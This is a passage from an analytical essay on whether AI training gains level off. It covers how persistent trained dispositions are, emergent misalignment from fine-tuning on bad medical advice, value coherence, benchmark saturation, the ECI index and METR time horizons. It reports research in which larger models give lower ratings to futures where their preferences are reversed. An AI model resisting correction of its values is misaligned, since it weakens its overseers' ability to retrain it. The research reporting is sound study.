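They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further, and the weaker spring here stands for the smaller dataset. In their theory,

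size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it

is roughly the same for every dataset. If a model has seen 1,000 times as much pretraining text as safety training, a small amount of new training would disturb its fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much. The theory treats all the data as if the model learned it together, whereas real training comes in stages, so the exact ratio is unlikely to hold.

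The one-score arithmetic used earlier explains the steep start but not why the better-trained models ended up worse. If two models start with scores of 10 and 5 and train on the same opposing examples, their scores move closer together, but the first model's score always stays higher. If the result is general, it must come from something this simple case leaves out, such as parameters shared between behaviours.

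Ji and colleagues also report that it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. They saved copies at three points in fine-tuning, then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones and earlier copies on answers from later ones. The loss was lower when training on the earlier copy's answers in all 27 comparisons. For one Llama2-7B pair it was 0.159 against 0.202, but for another the difference was only 0.0002. Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier copies may simply have written answers that were easier to imitate.

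Differences in answer length can also make experiments on reversal misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they accounted for most of the effect when a few good examples seemed at first to erase a model's misalignment almost immediately. Comparisons of how quickly two dispositions disappear therefore need training data matched for length and style.

The OpenAI experiment found greater resistance after training. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had already been through RL with the special conversations, and the other had no RL. The table shows the change in score.

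| Test | No RL | RL with trait conversations |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models got much worse at medicine, as the fine-tuning trained them to, but the damage spread much less beyond medicine in the model with RL. The comparison can't show that the special conversations caused this difference, because any long period of RL might have had the same effect.

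A test with misleading prompts was better controlled because both models had the same amount of RL. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the model with ordinary RL, but only from 0.455 to about 0.336 for the model whose training included the special conversations. Both models improved by about the same amount when a prompt asked for careful advice, so the special training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

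The findings from Ji and colleagues and from OpenAI do not directly contradict each other. Ji and colleagues used supervised training on small models and varied the amount. OpenAI used RL, which changes a model's other behaviour less than supervised training does, and reported resistance for only one amount of trait training. Its experiment shows that RL can come with greater resistance, but not that doubling the amount of RL would increase that resistance further.

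### Whether larger models have more coherent values

Another way for values to become stronger is to become more consistent with one another. To test this, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of possible events and asked which they would prefer. The 500 events included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers then gave each event a utility, a number for how much the model seems to value it. Their formula for the chance that a model prefers x to y is

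Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where μ is an event's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If one set of utilities predicts choices that the researchers held back, the model's preferences are coherent in this sense.

The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25% that random choices would give. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

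Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. These ratings are stated opinions about being changed, and an update works the same way regardless of the model's stated opinion. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. The study also compared different models, so it can't show that training one model for longer makes its values more coherent.

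Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test in *Incoherent Values?* and got less orderly results. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it would rather cure a painful disease than open a museum, it should also choose the cure when the disease is fatal. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison between two statements if it never chose a better version of the first less often than a worse one.

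| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with model size in this family, but every model did better when given time to reason. The test is demanding, since a dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. It can also be too lenient, because a model that chose all seven versions equally often would pass without distinguishing between them. Even so, Ajayi and colleagues show that a set of utilities can fit a model's choices well and still fail to predict how it responds when an option changes.

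Stated preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility measurements with seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

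A direct appeal to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the models could have worked harder. When the prize would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes. Dispositions that developers train directly may therefore affect a model's effort, while the rankings it gives in surveys do not.

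### Which kinds of strength have levelled off

Of these measures, only frequency has clearly levelled off in experiments. Stances often settle early in supervised fine-tuning, and preference training levels off at a predictable point if the penalty and the preferences stay fixed. None of the experiments on spread continued long after the model had mastered the narrow behaviour, so they cannot show whether its wider effects stop growing at the same time. The studies of coherence also don't settle what longer training would do.

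Resistance would be fairly simple to test. A researcher could give copies of one model increasing amounts of the same training, then count how many opposing examples it takes to bring each copy back to a 50% chance of showing the behaviour. Under the one-score arithmetic, resistance would keep growing without limit, but so slowly that further training would add little. Ji and colleagues came closest to this test. They used at most 10,000 desirable examples, and in their models more training made the behaviour easier to undo.

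## Whether successive models are levelling off

When performance levels off during a training run, the developer can start another run with a larger network, more text, a better grader or a new algorithm. Commercial developers release new models several times a year and usually change all of these together. So every run could level off while each new model still improves on the last by as much as before. To check this, researchers need a scale that covers models of very different strength.

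### An index with no maximum

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program estimates all three quantities from the scores, so it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and there is no highest possible score.

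The table lists some of the models that led the index when they came out.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Another Epoch estimate for the faster period is about 15 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 a year. By late 2026 the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares that older model with its rivals. Epoch changed its statistical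 method in November, so this score may not be strictly comparable with the 167.

A gain of 14 points multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by e^(14α), where α is the benchmark's slope. The odds rise by a factor of about 19 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and by a factor of about 3 on WeirdML, where models write machine-learning programs and the slope is 0.08.

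These figures show no sign of levelling off, though a brief stall could go unnoticed. The 90% interval around a recent model's score extends about three points either way, which is as much as the series gains in two or three months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The comparison tested for acceleration, and because none of the eight curves had a ceiling, it could not have identified an approaching plateau.

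### When a test is full

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version of the set. Scores on the corrected problems also rose steeply from model to model, so the corrections don't explain the improvement. Epoch AI reports 20% for OpenAI's best model of October 2025, 32% for GPT-5.2 two months later, and 100% for the best result so far.

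The benchmark is now saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. A chart of the best scores on this set will be flat from now on, though the models' ability in mathematics may still be growing. For example, under Epoch's formula, a model's expected score on ARC-AGI rises from 25% to 72% as its ECI goes from 140 to 150, but only from 99.4% to 99.9% as its ECI goes from 170 to 180.

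If an ability had really saturated, successive models would stop improving on several tests where higher scores were still possible. Scores on a single test can level off because some of the answers in its key are wrong.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so the index keeps needing harder ones. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. If harder tests were written too slowly, the index would become less precise for the strongest models, even while models kept improving. The index can also rise faster than models' abilities do, because developers can train specifically for well-known tests.

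### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that is easier to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimates rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to between three and four hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, which agrees with the ECI. When Epoch launched that index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months.

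An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. This is another case of benchmark saturation: when a model completes nearly every task, the results provide little more than a lower bound on its horizon.

METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities still improve exponentially with the new tasks.

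The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

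Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid early growth may therefore have come from measuring progress by task length. The growth since 2025 is harder to explain this way, because it took place above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take.

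### Work that is hard to check

Most of these measures use tasks that a program can grade, and RL works best on such tasks. Epoch makes this point about its own evidence of acceleration, which comes mainly from programming and mathematics.

Models have done less well at other kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

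These results describe ability at one moment, so they don't show a plateau. A model can fall short of a good employee and still be improving quickly. Using data from inside OpenAI, the writer Ramez Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks that models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This record covers only four months at one company, and it still shows growth. But it is a good reason not to assume that a doubling every four months on graded tasks carries over to work in general.

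### How flat curves can make a rising series

In the RL experiments described earlier, progress followed a curve that flattened towards an asymptote, and changing the recipe or model produced a new curve with a different asymptote. A series of such curves can still rise in a straight line overall. Suppose a developer trains one model a year and scores it on an index like the ECI, and each recipe has a ceiling 16 points above its starting score. Every three months of training closes half of the remaining gap. The next recipe starts where the last one stopped, so the score rises 15 points every year.

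| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 115 | 130 |
| After one quarter | 108 | 123 | 138 |
| After two | 112 | 127 | 142 |
| After three | 114 | 129 | 144 |
| After four | 115 | 130 | 145 |
| Ceiling | 116 | 131 | 146 |

Within any one run, the score rises by 8, 4, 2 and then 1 point, so an engineer watching it could fairly report that training has nearly stopped working. But a customer who sees only the finished models would see a steady gain of 15 points a year, with scores of 115, 130 and 145.

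The steady rise depends entirely on the supply of new recipes. If the fourth recipe had a ceiling only 8 points above its start, it would end the year at 152.5, and the annual gain would halve. No one could have predicted this from the first three columns. A straight line through past models reflects how often developers have found improvements and how large those were, so it can't guarantee the next one.

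Reasoning models did start a new curve of improvement. GPT-4.5, the best model without long reasoning in February 2025, scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and the reasoning models that followed it improved more than twice as fast.

It is much harder to say which part of the change was responsible. Over the same few months, developers used more RL, trained models to write out their reasoning, and spent more computation on each answer. The ECI can't separate these causes because its statistical method uses no information about time or computation, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains. It also can't separate them from larger networks, new data or better elicitation. Elicitation can matter a great deal, as ARC Prize's results from one model with two harnesses showed. A rising ECI is therefore no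 evidence that further updates to one network would keep improving it.

Improvements could also come faster if AI systems help to find them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises an investigation at Anthropic in which METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and reported no strong diminishing returns. However, the published version omits the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters most for whether the acceleration will last, so outsiders can't check it.

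### Ord's case for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL would soon become too expensive to drive much further progress. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. One plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the computation used for RL, and the other plots it against the computation used for inference, the process of producing answers. In each chart, accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in computation, but the RL line is half as steep. A hundred times more inference raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL raises it from about 33% to 66%.

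At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord then drew on earlier estimates that inference computation must grow 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training computation. Training computation grew by roughly 100-fold from each numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4.

| Gain | More inference | More RL |
|---|---|---|
| A small improvement | 3 times | 10 times |
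| From 20% to 80% on AIME | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Scaling up RL was cheap at first because developers had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to the total training cost. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached about that point in July 2025 and that its rivals were not far behind.

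He also argued that RL had helped mainly by making longer reasoning useful. In one of his comparisons, a reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much as its base model, and the extra length accounted for more of the gain than RL did at a fixed length. A developer pays for training once, but longer answers add to the cost of every use.

The best ECI score has risen by about 22 points since Ord wrote, which is evidence against a general stall. The rise does not refute his argument, because he allowed for one more jump from RL, and later gains may have come from longer reasoning, as he expected, or from better training recipes.

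His estimate of how much computation a given improvement requires is more open to question. It comes from a few charts by one company, OpenAI, which had removed the numbers from the computation axis of the o1 charts. The estimate may also change with the training recipe. In the chess experiments, models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL, and Khatri and colleagues found recipes that reached the same success rate with much less computation. An improvement equal to one GPT generation would require a millionfold increase only if nothing else improved.

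There is also evidence of gains that longer reasoning can't explain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that the model's time horizon without written reasoning was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks, and the gain could come from pretraining as easily as from RL. Still, the model seems to have become better at reasoning within a few forward passes.

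Astra also sometimes needs less time than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in simulated runs of about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

### What developers can afford

Ord's argument is about cost, so even if he is right, it does not establish a ceiling on ability. Suppose a system can solve an engineering problem, but only with $10,000 worth of reasoning, and a customer will pay $100. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the customer will be able to afford the solution in two years, without any change in what the system can do with an unlimited budget. A lower price wouldn't help if the system lacked a necessary fact and had no way to find it out.

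The price of a given score is falling. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares commercial models, found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of intelligence tests at about 40% of the cost per task. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of tasks stayed the same, reasoning could become 100 times as long in about three years and 1,000 times as long in about four and a half. But the number of tasks is also growing, so each one gets a smaller share of the capacity.

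The highest-scoring models are getting slow and expensive to use. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that Claude Fable 5.2, which led the same index in November 2026 with a score of 65, averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. The model also wrote almost four times as much as the typical competitor. That may be a good price for an overnight software check, but it is far too much for answering routine customer emails.

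Spending on AI computation and infrastructure can't keep growing at its recent rate. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That is about a 90-fold increase in the annual rate. Another 90-fold increase would bring it to about $3.7 trillion a year, so limited budgets may slow progress from one model to the next long before any network reaches the limit of what it could learn.
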